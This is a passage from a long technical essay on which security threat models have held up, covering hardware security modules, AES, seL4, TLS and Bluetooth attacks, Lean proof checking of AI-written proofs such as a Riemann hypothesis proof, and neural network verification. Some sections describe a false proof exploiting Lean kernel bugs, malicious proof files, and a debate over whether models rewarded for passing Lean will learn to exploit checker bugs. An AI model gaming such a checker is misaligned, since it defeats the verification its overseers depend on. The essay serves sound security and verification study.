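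Counting operations gives only a rough idea of how much an attacker can do. A hardware security module made by Prism had about 25 basic commands, one-sixth as many as the CCA, but Bond and Anderson extracted its master key too. qmail's external interface was simple, but one of its inputs could be 4 gigabytes long. A limit on message size would have stopped the remote attack.

Combinations of commands matter more, because the output of one CCA command can become the input of the next. The diode treats each flash of light the same way whatever came before it, so an attacker gains nothing by changing the order of the flashes. With 150 commands, the CCA allows about 76 billion sequences of five, too many to check by hand even before the attacker chooses the inputs. Bond and Anderson wrote a program that traced how the Visa module's commands could turn one kind of data into another, and it found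 an attack they had missed. The attacker enters an account number as if it were a key, then has the module encrypt this "key" under the PIN key, which produces the customer's PIN.

Such an analysis would have to be redone whenever someone added a command. The CCA accepted keys with identical halves because it supported old equipment as well as new. Anderson writes that Visa's demands for new payment features sometimes created vulnerabilities in every maker's modules at once. Nobody can add commands to the diode, but its owner can still break its assumptions by connecting the two networks another way.

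According to Anderson, many banks now buy expensive hardware security modules mainly to satisfy the rules, and rely on other access controls to keep attackers away from them. Some firms sell firewalls to protect the modules from malicious commands.

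## What the lasting cases have in common

The IBM 4758's casing and its banking software guarded the same keys, but only the casing withstood attack. There are a limited number of ways to tamper with the casing, so IBM's engineers could check them all. Nobody had done this for the ways an employee could use the software's commands.

In the other cases where a threat model held, the designers had also listed what the attacker could touch, see and send, and had promised security that did not depend on how the attacker used those powers. But the designers of several systems that failed had made the same kind of promise, so it can't explain success by itself. The table lists six systems that lasted, then three that did not.

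| Case | Promise | Interface | Object | Evidence | Attackers | Where attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | Looks random to anyone without the key | Blocks in, blocks out | 10 to 14 rounds, unchanged since 1998 | Failed attacks, partial proofs | Cryptographers worldwide, for over 25 years | Timing, power use and misuse; two bits lost inside the model |
| seL4 | Code follows its specification | Kernel calls from any program | About 10,000 lines, with proofs repaired after changes | Machine-checked proof | DARPA's red team, users, developers | Trusted cache and register code, unverified versions |
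| CompCert's proven stages | Machine code does only what the source allows | Any C program with defined behaviour | Compiler under development | Machine-checked proof | Six processor-years of random programs | Unproven front end, processor model |
| Rebuilt quadcopter | No takeover by radio or from the camera software | Radio link, Linux partition | About 100,000 lines | Partial proofs, red-team tests | Experts with the source code, for two six-week periods | Nowhere in the rebuilt parts |
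| Fox data diode | No data flows back | One optical input, power supply | Fixed hardware without software | Formal model, evaluation | Paid evaluators | The permitted direction is open by design |
| IBM 4758 casing | Nobody nearby can extract the keys | The outside of a box | Fixed hardware | Certification, failed attacks | Cambridge researchers, for five years | The banking software inside |
| qmail | Nobody can use it to steal or corrupt data | Mail of any size | Small program, unchanged since 1998 | Review, use, a cash reward | Volunteers and auditors, for 23 years | Inside the model |
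| SIKE | Keys stay secret even if the attacker can have other messages decrypted | Public keys and messages | Short, fixed design | Public review | Cryptographers in an open contest | Inside the model |
| WPA2 | Traffic stays private from anyone in radio range | Radio messages in any order | Standard of over 3,000 pages | Proof of key agreement only | Academic researchers | Inside the model |

### Powers instead of techniques

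*On Post-Modern Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2006) explains why designers should not assume that an attacker will use particular methods. The attacker acts after the designer has finished, and usually does harm in a way the designer did not expect. A designer can therefore justify assumptions about an attacker's computing power, but not about the attacker's strategy.

The designers of the IBM casing and of AES made general promises, even though they had particular attack techniques in mind. Each design also included a defence that did not depend on the attacker using a particular technique. The casing had its mesh, and the cipher had four spare rounds. Known techniques helped the designers decide what to build but did not limit what they promised, as with the attack catalogues in DARPA's trials.

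A harder objection is that designers may never finish a list of an attacker's powers either. Koblitz and Menezes (2019) give TLS as an example in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*. Older versions attached a tag to each message, padded the result to fill a whole number of blocks, and encrypted it.

- In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that this order of steps was secure and assured readers that current implementations were safe. His model left out the padding.
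- In 2003 four researchers showed how to recover protected text by sending altered messages and timing the rejections, which revealed whether the padding or the tag was wrong.
- The designers of TLS 1.1 (2006) made the receiver carry on after finding bad padding, so that both rejections took nearly the same time. In 2011 Kenneth Paterson and two colleagues published a new proof, on the condition that a rejection reveals nothing about its cause.
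- In 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Paterson exploited the small difference in timing that remained.

A list of attackers' powers is still better than a list of their techniques, because each entry covers more attacks. If a program's running time does not depend on its secrets, no timing attack can extract them, including attacks that nobody has published. But somebody has to be able to complete the list. An engineer can do this for a data diode by tracing every fibre and wire that enters it, but nobody can trace all the caches and prediction tables of a modern processor in the same way.

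Some theorists have tried to cover all side channels at once by assuming that an attacker learns at most some fraction of a key's bits, such as half. Koblitz and Menezes object that nobody can assure a user that no attack will reveal more than half, and they see no alternative to ad hoc countermeasures. Listing an attacker's powers therefore works best when people can inspect every connection between the system and the attacker.

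### Properties that every lasting system had

With so few systems to compare, a property can be called necessary only in the weak sense that every system that lasted had it. Three properties meet that test, but each was also present in a system that failed.

All six had a promise that covered every method within the listed powers. So did SIKE, which fell to an ordinary computer in minutes. The powers also have to include the number of targets, which the classic definitions of secure encryption and signatures left out by considering only one user. Suppose an attack succeeds against one user with probability *ε*. For roughly the same effort, an attacker who aims at *n* users often has a chance of about

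*n × ε*

of defeating at least one of them. A chance of 2⁻⁴⁰ is negligible for one person, but with a billion users (about 2³⁰) it grows to 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Clayton and Bond's attack on the IBM module used the same arithmetic when it searched for any one of 16,384 keys.

The lasting systems also had interfaces that their designers could list completely, at least at the level their promises covered. That was not enough to save the Prism security module, which had only about 25 basic commands. It is also easy to list an interface wrongly, as a failure in Bluetooth shows. Two Bluetooth devices can agree on a key by sending each other a point on an elliptic curve, which is a pair of numbers (*x*, *y*). Each device then displays a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the two match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof of this method's security.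 Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann presented an attack that worked on every implementation, as Koblitz and Menezes recount:

1. An attacker between the devices replaces *y* with 0 in both messages. The six-digit number depends only on the *x* values and some random numbers, so the displays still match.
2. The altered point is not on the intended curve. It lies on a different one, where adding the point to itself gives zero.
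3. Each device multiplies the point it received by its own secret number. If that number is even, the result is zero.
4. Both secret numbers are even a quarter of the time. Both devices then use a key of zero, which the attacker knows.

Lindell had treated each point as a single object and used all of it to compute the six-digit number, so in his version the displays would almost certainly have differed. His proof assumed that devices accept only points on a curve, but the real devices accepted any pair of numbers.

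Finally, nobody relied on old evidence for a changed system. AES has stayed the same since 1998, and seL4's developers repair their proofs when they change the verified kernel. But qmail's code also stayed the same, and an old mistake in it became a security hole once memory was cheap. Small size isn't necessary, but it helps by making the evidence easier to produce. It doesn't guarantee security, since MD5 and SHA-1 were also small and both were broken.

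### Properties that helped

AES's designers could add four extra rounds as a security margin and still have a fast cipher, whereas HAWK's designers would have had to double the size of its keys, which would have removed much of its appeal. A margin doesn't help against some attacks. Larger keys barely delayed the attack on SIKE, and seL4 lasted without any margin of this kind.

Designers sometimes remove a safety margin because a proof suggests it is unnecessary. In the key-agreement protocol MQV, each side checks the other's public key, which prevents a known attack. Krawczyk designed a faster variant and dropped the check because his security proof seemed to hold without it. The proof had flaws, and Koblitz and Menezes report that the attack worked against some versions of the new protocol.

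Years of public attempts to break a system, with credit for anyone who succeeds, matter most when there is no proof that the system is secure. They are the main reason to trust AES. But even with a reward on offer, nobody published a working attack on qmail until 15 years after Guninski reported its flaw. People with strong incentives to break elliptic curves studied them for four decades, and even that was not enough if Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, is right about the 256-bit versions.

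Writing down assumptions helps users and investigators, but it doesn't make the assumptions true. Paterson and his colleagues stated their condition about rejected messages two years before AlFardan and Paterson showed that real software violated it. The seL4 researchers had also listed cache management as an assumption before that assumption failed.

A specification can also hold for decades without matching what users want. The standard definition of a secure signature dates from 1984 and requires that nobody can forge Alice's signature. It doesn't prevent Bob from claiming a signature that Alice made. Suppose Alice signs her numbers in an online lottery and wins. With some signature schemes, Bob can then create his own key under which her signature is valid, and collect the prize. In 2015 someone found such an attack on a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates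 that websites use to prove their identity. It would have let an attacker obtain a certificate for any website, but the designers fixed the draft before anyone used it. Putting the signer's public key in each message and checking for it would have stopped the usual forms of the attack, but the 1984 definition doesn't require this.

Aumasson mentions a similar mismatch in VSH, a hash function with a proof that collisions are hard to find. It turned out not to resist attackers who start with a fingerprint and look for a message that produces it. A close match with users' wishes doesn't make a system safe either. qmail's promise failed even though it was almost exactly what people want from a mail server.

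### The argument over proofs

Cryptographers have argued about the value of security proofs since at least the 1990s, when Victor Shoup wrote that proofs "rule out all possible shortcuts, even ones we have not yet even imagined". Koblitz and Menezes reply that this claim has repeatedly turned out to be wrong. *Another look at "provable security"* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2007), the earlier paper that began their criticism, argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography.

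Goldreich answered an early online version of that article and called its claims "utterly wrong". In his view, designers need clear goals, clear assumptions and a rigorous argument that the assumptions guarantee the goals. He prefers simple assumptions, such as that some calculation is hard to reverse, because they are easier to judge than a whole design. He argues that intuition is a poor substitute because designers have to rely on their own when what matters is the attacker's.

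Degabriele, Paterson and Watson (2011), in *Provable Security in the Real World*, see an important role for proofs but warn that attacks can fall outside a proof's scope. They judge Krawczyk's TLS proof mathematically correct but say his model does not accurately capture how TLS works in practice. They also worry that practitioners who take proofs as absolute statements will lose faith in provable security altogether when an attack falls outside the model.

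The TLS and Bluetooth attacks discredit how people advertised the proofs more than the reasoning in them, because the attacks did not defeat a correct proof of the real protocol. Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs rule out some kinds of attack and so let testers concentrate on others. But they raise two objections that Goldreich's principles don't answer.

Published proofs are often wrong. In 2026 Aumasson asked language models to look for mistakes in papers from EUROCRYPT, a leading cryptography conference, and they found problems in most of the proofs. The theorems may still be true, but a reader can't rely on the published arguments for them.

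The other is that a correct proof may promise almost nothing at the key sizes people use. Supporters of lattice cryptography often cite a theorem that connects breaking a scheme's underlying problem to solving a different lattice problem in its hardest cases. For one reasonable choice of sizes, Koblitz, Menezes and their co-authors worked out that

*if someone can solve the first problem in time T, someone with a quantum computer can solve the second in time 2⁵⁰⁴ × T.*

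This theorem is useful to a user only if the second problem takes more than 2⁵⁰⁴ steps to solve, and few people have studied how hard it is at the relevant settings. ML-KEM belongs to the same family of schemes, and its good record so far comes more from nine years of failed attacks than from theorems of this kind.

Defenders of proofs have responded by checking them by computer and extending them towards the code that people run. The case for this, made in the slides for *Reconciling Provable Security and Practical Cryptography*, is that proofs usually concern algorithms, while attackers target executable code. The records of the verified parts of seL4 and CompCert support the approach. Handwritten proofs in cryptography have a worse record, including KINDI's false lemma and Krawczyk's variant of MQV.

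### Other explanations for the record

The lasting systems may have little in common except that people noticed them afterwards. This possibility is a serious problem for the ciphers and public-key schemes. Nearly half of the 69 post-quantum submissions were broken, although they made the same kind of security promise as AES, so nobody in 2017 could have used a list of attacker powers to decide which ones to trust. Hindsight is a weaker explanation for the verified software, because nobody could have picked the winners after seeing the results. The researchers who tested CompCert compared it with ten other compilers, seL4's verified versions have fewer defects than unverified versions by the same developers, and DARPA chose its aircraft before the red team had attacked the rebuilt versions.

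Attackers may also have left the strong parts alone because there was an easier way in. Thieves who want an AES key have good reason to measure timing rather than attack the mathematics. Koblitz and Menezes note that security proofs can even help attackers by showing them where not to waste effort. But some tests did target the strong parts. Academics who attack seven-round AES gain nothing by going around the cipher, and DARPA's organizers deliberately put the red team inside the Linux partition, where it had to break the isolation itself. There is no comparable evidence for the diode. A spy who can send malware in the permitted direction has little reason to study the photocell, so the diode's record may mostly reflect attackers' lack of interest.

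Someone may also have broken these systems and kept quiet. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December make this harder to dismiss, because they "have always existed" and the public record had shown no sign of them. Since the two companies found them separately, others may soon find them too. Bruce Schneier, whom Tsai quotes, expects restrictions on AI cryptography research to help for only a few months, until open-source models catch up.

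The available evidence on AES points the other way but doesn't settle the matter. Green notes that the NSA has tested the cipher extensively in private, and Aumasson thinks the most significant result of Anthropic's July work may be that its model found nothing stronger than a seven-round attack. Secrecy is a smaller worry for a machine-checked proof, because anyone can rerun the checker, but it is still a worry for the proof's assumptions. Every theorem would still be correct even if someone secretly knew of another fault in seL4's cache code or a new way to make memory change by itself.

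### Questions for a new system

1. What must never happen, and would users agree that this is what they want to prevent?
2. What can an attacker touch, see and send, including malformed inputs, error messages and timing? How many users or copies can they attack at once?
3. Does the promise cover every method that uses those powers, or only techniques that somebody has listed?
4. Has anyone analysed every possible sequence of inputs, or only tested some of them?
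5. If there is a proof, has a computer checked it, and does it apply to the version people run?
6. Which assumptions does the promise depend on, can ordinary users satisfy them, and will the system stop safely if one becomes false?
7. Who has to renew the evidence when the system or its surroundings change?
8. How close has the best attack come, and how much would a larger margin cost?
9. Who has tried to break the system, with what access, for how long and for what reward?
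10. What result would its designers accept as a break, and did they write that down before the attacks began?

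## AI whose output is checked by a proof checker

Of all the ways people use AI, having a proof checker verify a model's mathematical proofs looks most like the security systems that held up against skilled attackers. The model doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a small, reliable program checks what it writes. The model may make mistakes or try to cheat, and its proof may be too long for anyone to read, but the proof counts only if the checker accepts it.

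### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people can also state theorems and prove them. A proof that the square of an odd number is odd, adapted from slides by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, takes three lines:

```
def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, 2 * k + 1 = n
theorem odd_square (n : Nat) : IsOdd n → IsOdd (n * n) := by
  rintro ⟨k, rfl⟩; exact ⟨2 * k * k + 2 * k, by ring⟩
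```

The top line defines *n* as odd if it equals 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*. The middle line states the theorem. The bottom line proves it by taking the *k* that belongs to *n* and offering 2*k*² + 2*k* as the matching number for *n* × *n*. A program called `ring`, which does routine algebra, then confirms that

*(2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.*

Programs like `ring` are called tactics. Some are large and complicated and may have bugs. But each one has to write out its proof in a much simpler language, and a program called the kernel checks the result. A bug in a tactic therefore can't make Lean accept a false theorem, as the Lean reference manual explains.

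The kernel contains little more than the rules of Lean's logic. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for programmers, describes it as small enough for dedicated amateurs to write their own version. Users can export a finished proof to a data file and run other checkers on it. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete alternative to Lean's own kernel, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) counted 36 checkers in a public collection by December 2026. A false proof must pass every checker the user runs, so the user doesn't depend on any one of them being correct.

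### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, ζ, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. In words, the Lean version is:

*For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.*

The condition *s* ≠ 1 is there because ζ is infinite at that point, while a function in Lean has to return some value for every input.

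On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It also covers a generalized version of the hypothesis, for functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds:

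- The formal statement is right. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the files and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement of the hypothesis sixteen months earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

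*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the size of the exported proof as 61.6 gigabytes. An independent checker, nanoda, took 28 minutes to check it on 80 processor threads. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026), at the University of Waterloo, reports recompiling all the files, listing the axioms, and running both Lean's kernel and nanoda with no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of only about 76,000 lines that proves identical statements. Rubinstein checked that too, and six kernels accepted it after five hours.

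Mathematicians knew the proof was correct before they understood it. By 22 November, Rubinstein's guide to the argument, written with three AI models, had reached 265 pages and still assumed thirteen intermediate claims without proof, although the Lean proof itself has no gaps.

### Proving the wrong thing

A proof checker doesn't verify that a formal statement means what its readers think. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when *n* is at least 3 and *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers. A natural way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous, because the checker accepts the proof.

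Sometimes the Lean code doesn't attempt to prove a paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena counts around 38 in which the code doesn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI hadn't said that the code did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might assume so.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short and uses well-studied definitions, but other statements are much harder to inspect. In an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, just stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its writer had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations* leaves out one extension of the hypothesis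 because Mathlib's version of the function involved returns a meaningless 0 wherever its series doesn't converge, and a straightforward statement would count those as genuine zeros.

A dishonest author could also add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. One false axiom is enough to prove anything. Lean can list every axiom a theorem uses, and the Riemann proof uses only the three standard ones. Contradictory assumptions are harder to spot because they add nothing to that list. If a theorem assumes that *n* is both odd and even, its author can prove anything about *n*. Rute (2025) warned of this trick in AI-written proofs but said such problems had been rare.

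### False proofs that passed

Breitner, who works on Lean, writes that people found very few serious bugs in its kernel until 2026, when AI models became good at finding them. In July, Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The bug could make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if hostile code ran in the same process as the kernel. The procedure recommended for untrusted proofs runs such code in a separate process from the kernel, so Lean's release notes (2026) described it as safe.

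On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number, and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains how the false proof passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker. The kernel skipped a check on part of certain data-type definitions. The old nanoda made that check but had an unrelated bug. The proof put its invalid step in the part the kernel didn't check, in a form that the old nanoda accepted.

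This attack succeeded within the threat model, since the attacker only needed to submit a proof, and the notes from Lean (2026) acknowledge that the bug worked even against the recommended procedure. The attack also shows the limits of using several checkers. If two checkers each accept a particular false proof one time in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both will accept it one time in a million. That calculation is reasonable for accidents, but an attacker who knows a bug in each checker can write a single proof that exploits both.

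Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he had never heard of an independent checker catching an error that had got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared the extra checking to towing a spare car that breaks down too. Two days later, however, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system for cybersecurity had found several other mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, had caught all of them.

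Lean's developers have since added checkers that come with their own proofs. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved under Breitner's close supervision that everything it accepts is true in a model built from set theory. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker's own code, assuming that set theory is consistent. The argument is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, worries more about the compiler and runtime, the supporting code that con-leche needs to run. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust. The translation, con-ron, has a proof that it follows the same checking algorithm, and a bug in Lean's runtime is unlikely to also exist in Rust's.

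That worry is realistic. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault in how Lean cuts up text, which made the marks of a successful check appear beside a nonsensical proof. The fault was outside the kernel and affected stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version used to compile the 17 million lines. Without the outside checkers, those marks would have been poor evidence for the Riemann hypothesis.

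### Keeping the proof away from the checker

Lean files can run arbitrary programs while a computer compiles them. A malicious one could delete the user's files or alter Lean itself, after which no check on that machine would mean much. The Lean manual classes AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious. For high-risk cases it recommends a tool called comparator, which works as follows:

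1. Someone the user trusts writes the theorem's statement in a separate file.
2. Comparator compiles the untrusted proof inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer.
3. It exports the proof as plain data, which can't run.
4. Outside the sandbox, it checks the data and compares the theorem with the trusted statement.

The comparison also catches contradictory assumptions that an author has slipped in. Rubinstein's university computers don't allow the sandbox, so he ran comparator without it, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

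In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two specialists bet on whether a flawed AI proof would pass comparator within a year and then survive at least 48 hours of expert scrutiny. The one who expects this argues that AI companies will train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, which also rewards any trick that Lean accepts. The other points out that an attack has to be contained in an inert data file, which experts can examine in many ways. For instance, when the faulty definition from the Collatz proof is written as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error at once. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked.

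### Software that comes with a proof

The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, more work than most software projects could take on. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, argues that language models could change this, because once a statement is right, it hardly matters what its proof looks like. Models are already good at supplying proofs. Stérin (2026), in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the 260 lemmas of a proof about how long a four-state computing machine can run before it stops. The model proved 258 of them in Rocq, another proof assistant, with no help beyond the prompt. People had already chosen the lemmas, so the result is little evidence of whether a model can decide what needs proving. People had also already proved them, and the model may have seen those proofs in training.

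That decision matters more for software than for mathematics. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presents a project in which an AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that

*decompress(compress(data)) = data*

for any data under about a gigabyte, at every compression level. Two programs that left the data untouched would satisfy this theorem as well. The new library also passed zlib's test suite, which makes such a trivial solution unlikely, but that assurance comes from testing.

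The theorem also covers only data that the library itself has compressed, and an attacker would send other data. A tester did this in April 2026 and found two faults outside the proofs. The part that reads ZIP archives didn't check the stated size of a file's contents, so a malicious file could make it fail. The other fault was in Lean's runtime. When a program tried to read 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the runtime added a little space for its own records, the total wrapped around as it had in qmail, and the runtime reserved only 23 bytes. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the overflow.

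Some researchers test whether models can also write the specification. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* reports that the CLEVER benchmark requires a model's specification to be equivalent to a reference version. This check needs a correct specification written beforehand, which real projects lack.

### How far the resemblance goes

Checked mathematics does well on the checklist from the lasting cases. The checker guarantees exactly what mathematicians want, and the guarantee covers every possible proof. A break is easy to recognise because the checker accepts a proof of a contradiction. Lean's developers didn't argue about whether the Collatz trick was in scope, and they had a fix an hour after the bug report.

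The answers about time and scrutiny are weaker. AI has been finding kernel bugs for only a few months, and con-leche is even newer. The developers are also simplifying Lean's logic, so Breitner has to keep repairing con-leche's proof, much as seL4's developers do after changing their kernel.

Independent checking may become harder as proofs grow. Sutherland's procedure for the Riemann proof needs about 100 gigabytes of memory. The Xena post reports that its writer couldn't compile Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem until Anthropic, whose work was being examined, lent a large enough machine. De Moura mentions a project of more than 50 million lines and says the current way of running external checkers doesn't scale to that size. Shorter proofs would help, and the 76,000-line version shows how much shorter some could be.

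For software, the hardest question on the checklist is the first one, whether users would agree that the specification describes what they want. Claude could write a valid proof that a program meets its specification even though both contain the same mistake, as happened with seL4. The checker also examines only the proof it receives, so if the model has internet access while it works, the check doesn't cover what else the model does online.

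## Small neural networks with proven properties

A proof checker examines what a model writes and leaves the model itself unexamined. If a neural network is small enough, researchers can prove things about the network directly. The theorem usually has the form

*for every input x in region X, the output N(x) lies in region Y.*

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed numbers called weights and adds the products. It then usually applies a ReLU, which turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged.

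*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses a toy network with two ReLUs that computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Suppose someone wants to prove that its output never exceeds 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1. Bounding each ReLU separately shows only that the output is at most 2, because each ReLU gives at most 1. Splitting the problem into cases gives the proof. If *x* is positive, the second ReLU gives zero and the output is *x*. If *x* is negative, the first gives zero and the output is −*x*, so the output is at most 1 either way. But a network with 300 ReLUs could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a practical verifier has to avoid most of the splitting.

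### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Its designers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, engineers trained 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft and the intruder are at the same height, with that time rounded to one of a few values.

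Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and takes five numbers: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. The choices are "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees a second), and a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees a second).

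Engineers had previously tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice somewhere between the tested points. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of a prototype, including these:

| Situation | Required behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, 4 ran out of time |
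| The same | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead (two properties) | Never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for the 1 network checked |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for the 1 network checked |

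The last failure was a real fault, which the developers planned to fix by retraining the network. They accepted the 35 failures in the second row because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. That may be sensible, but they dropped the requirement after seeing it fail, so it can't count as one that held.

Reluplex looks for an input that violates the property. It writes the network as linear equations and treats each ReLU as an extra rule, which it may temporarily break. It then repairs one broken rule or bound at a time, and splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. After a split, it recalculates the bounds on the other nodes. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. If every case ends in a contradiction, no violating input exists and the property is proved. The first row of the table still took about four and a half days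 to compute.

### From 300 ReLUs to 138 million parameters

Verifiers have become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, computes bounds for whole layers at once on a graphics card and splits cases only where the bounds are too loose. It also proved all 18 properties set for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

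The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, though. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change. The competition also included two small vision transformers, which have the same basic design as language models and at most 76,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of their 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the people who set the problems had already removed most images with known counterexamples. A tool that answered "proved" every time would have matched that score, and ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition.

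Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one such answer. α,β-CROWN gave one, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Lean's users can have a small program check each finished proof, but users of these 13 tools generally have to trust the whole verifier. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to make every tool produce a proof that others can check. Such proofs would be especially useful for Vibecheck, the second-place tool, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. Vibecheck gave no wrong answers, but testing alone can't prove that it never will.

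### Certified image classifiers

Attackers can often make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing a picture so slightly that people don't notice. Researchers have proposed many defences against the known ways of finding such changes, and others have then found new ways. By 2018, three papers had shown that 18 of these defences were weaker than first reported, according to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018).

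A certified defence instead limits how much the attacker may change and covers every change within that limit. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved such a guarantee for a classifier built in two steps:

1. Add random noise to the picture many times and run an ordinary classifier on each noisy copy.
2. Answer with the class that comes up most often.

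Let σ (sigma) be the strength of the noise, *pA* the probability of the most common class, and *pB* the probability of the runner-up. The answer can't change as long as the total change to the picture is less than

*R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).*

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5, *pA* is 0.99 and *pB* is 0.01, then

*R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16.*

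The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel value, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A total change of 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to alter a thousand pixels by 8 brightness levels each out of 255.

The proof asks which classifier would suffer most from a given change, if all we know about it is *pA*. The answer is one that divides all possible pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to the change. After a change of size *d*, this worst classifier still gives the original class with probability

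*Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ).*

In the example, this is 91% for a change of 0.5 and falls to 50% at 1.16, where another class could take over. No real classifier can do worse, so the theorem needs no assumptions about the network inside the classifier and works even for very large networks. Because nobody can calculate *pA* exactly for a large network, the defender has to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with very high probability but not with certainty.

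Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier gets right and whose answers have been proved not to change under any permitted alteration. The 2019 figures below come from smoothing. The 2026 figures come from using α,β-CROWN to check recent classifiers that Ladner and colleagues call state of the art.

| Pictures | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
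| ImageNet, 2019 | Total below 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| ImageNet, 2019 | Total below 3 | 44% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, 2026 | Each pixel value by up to 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 2026 | Each pixel value by up to 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet, 2026 | Each pixel value by up to 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% |

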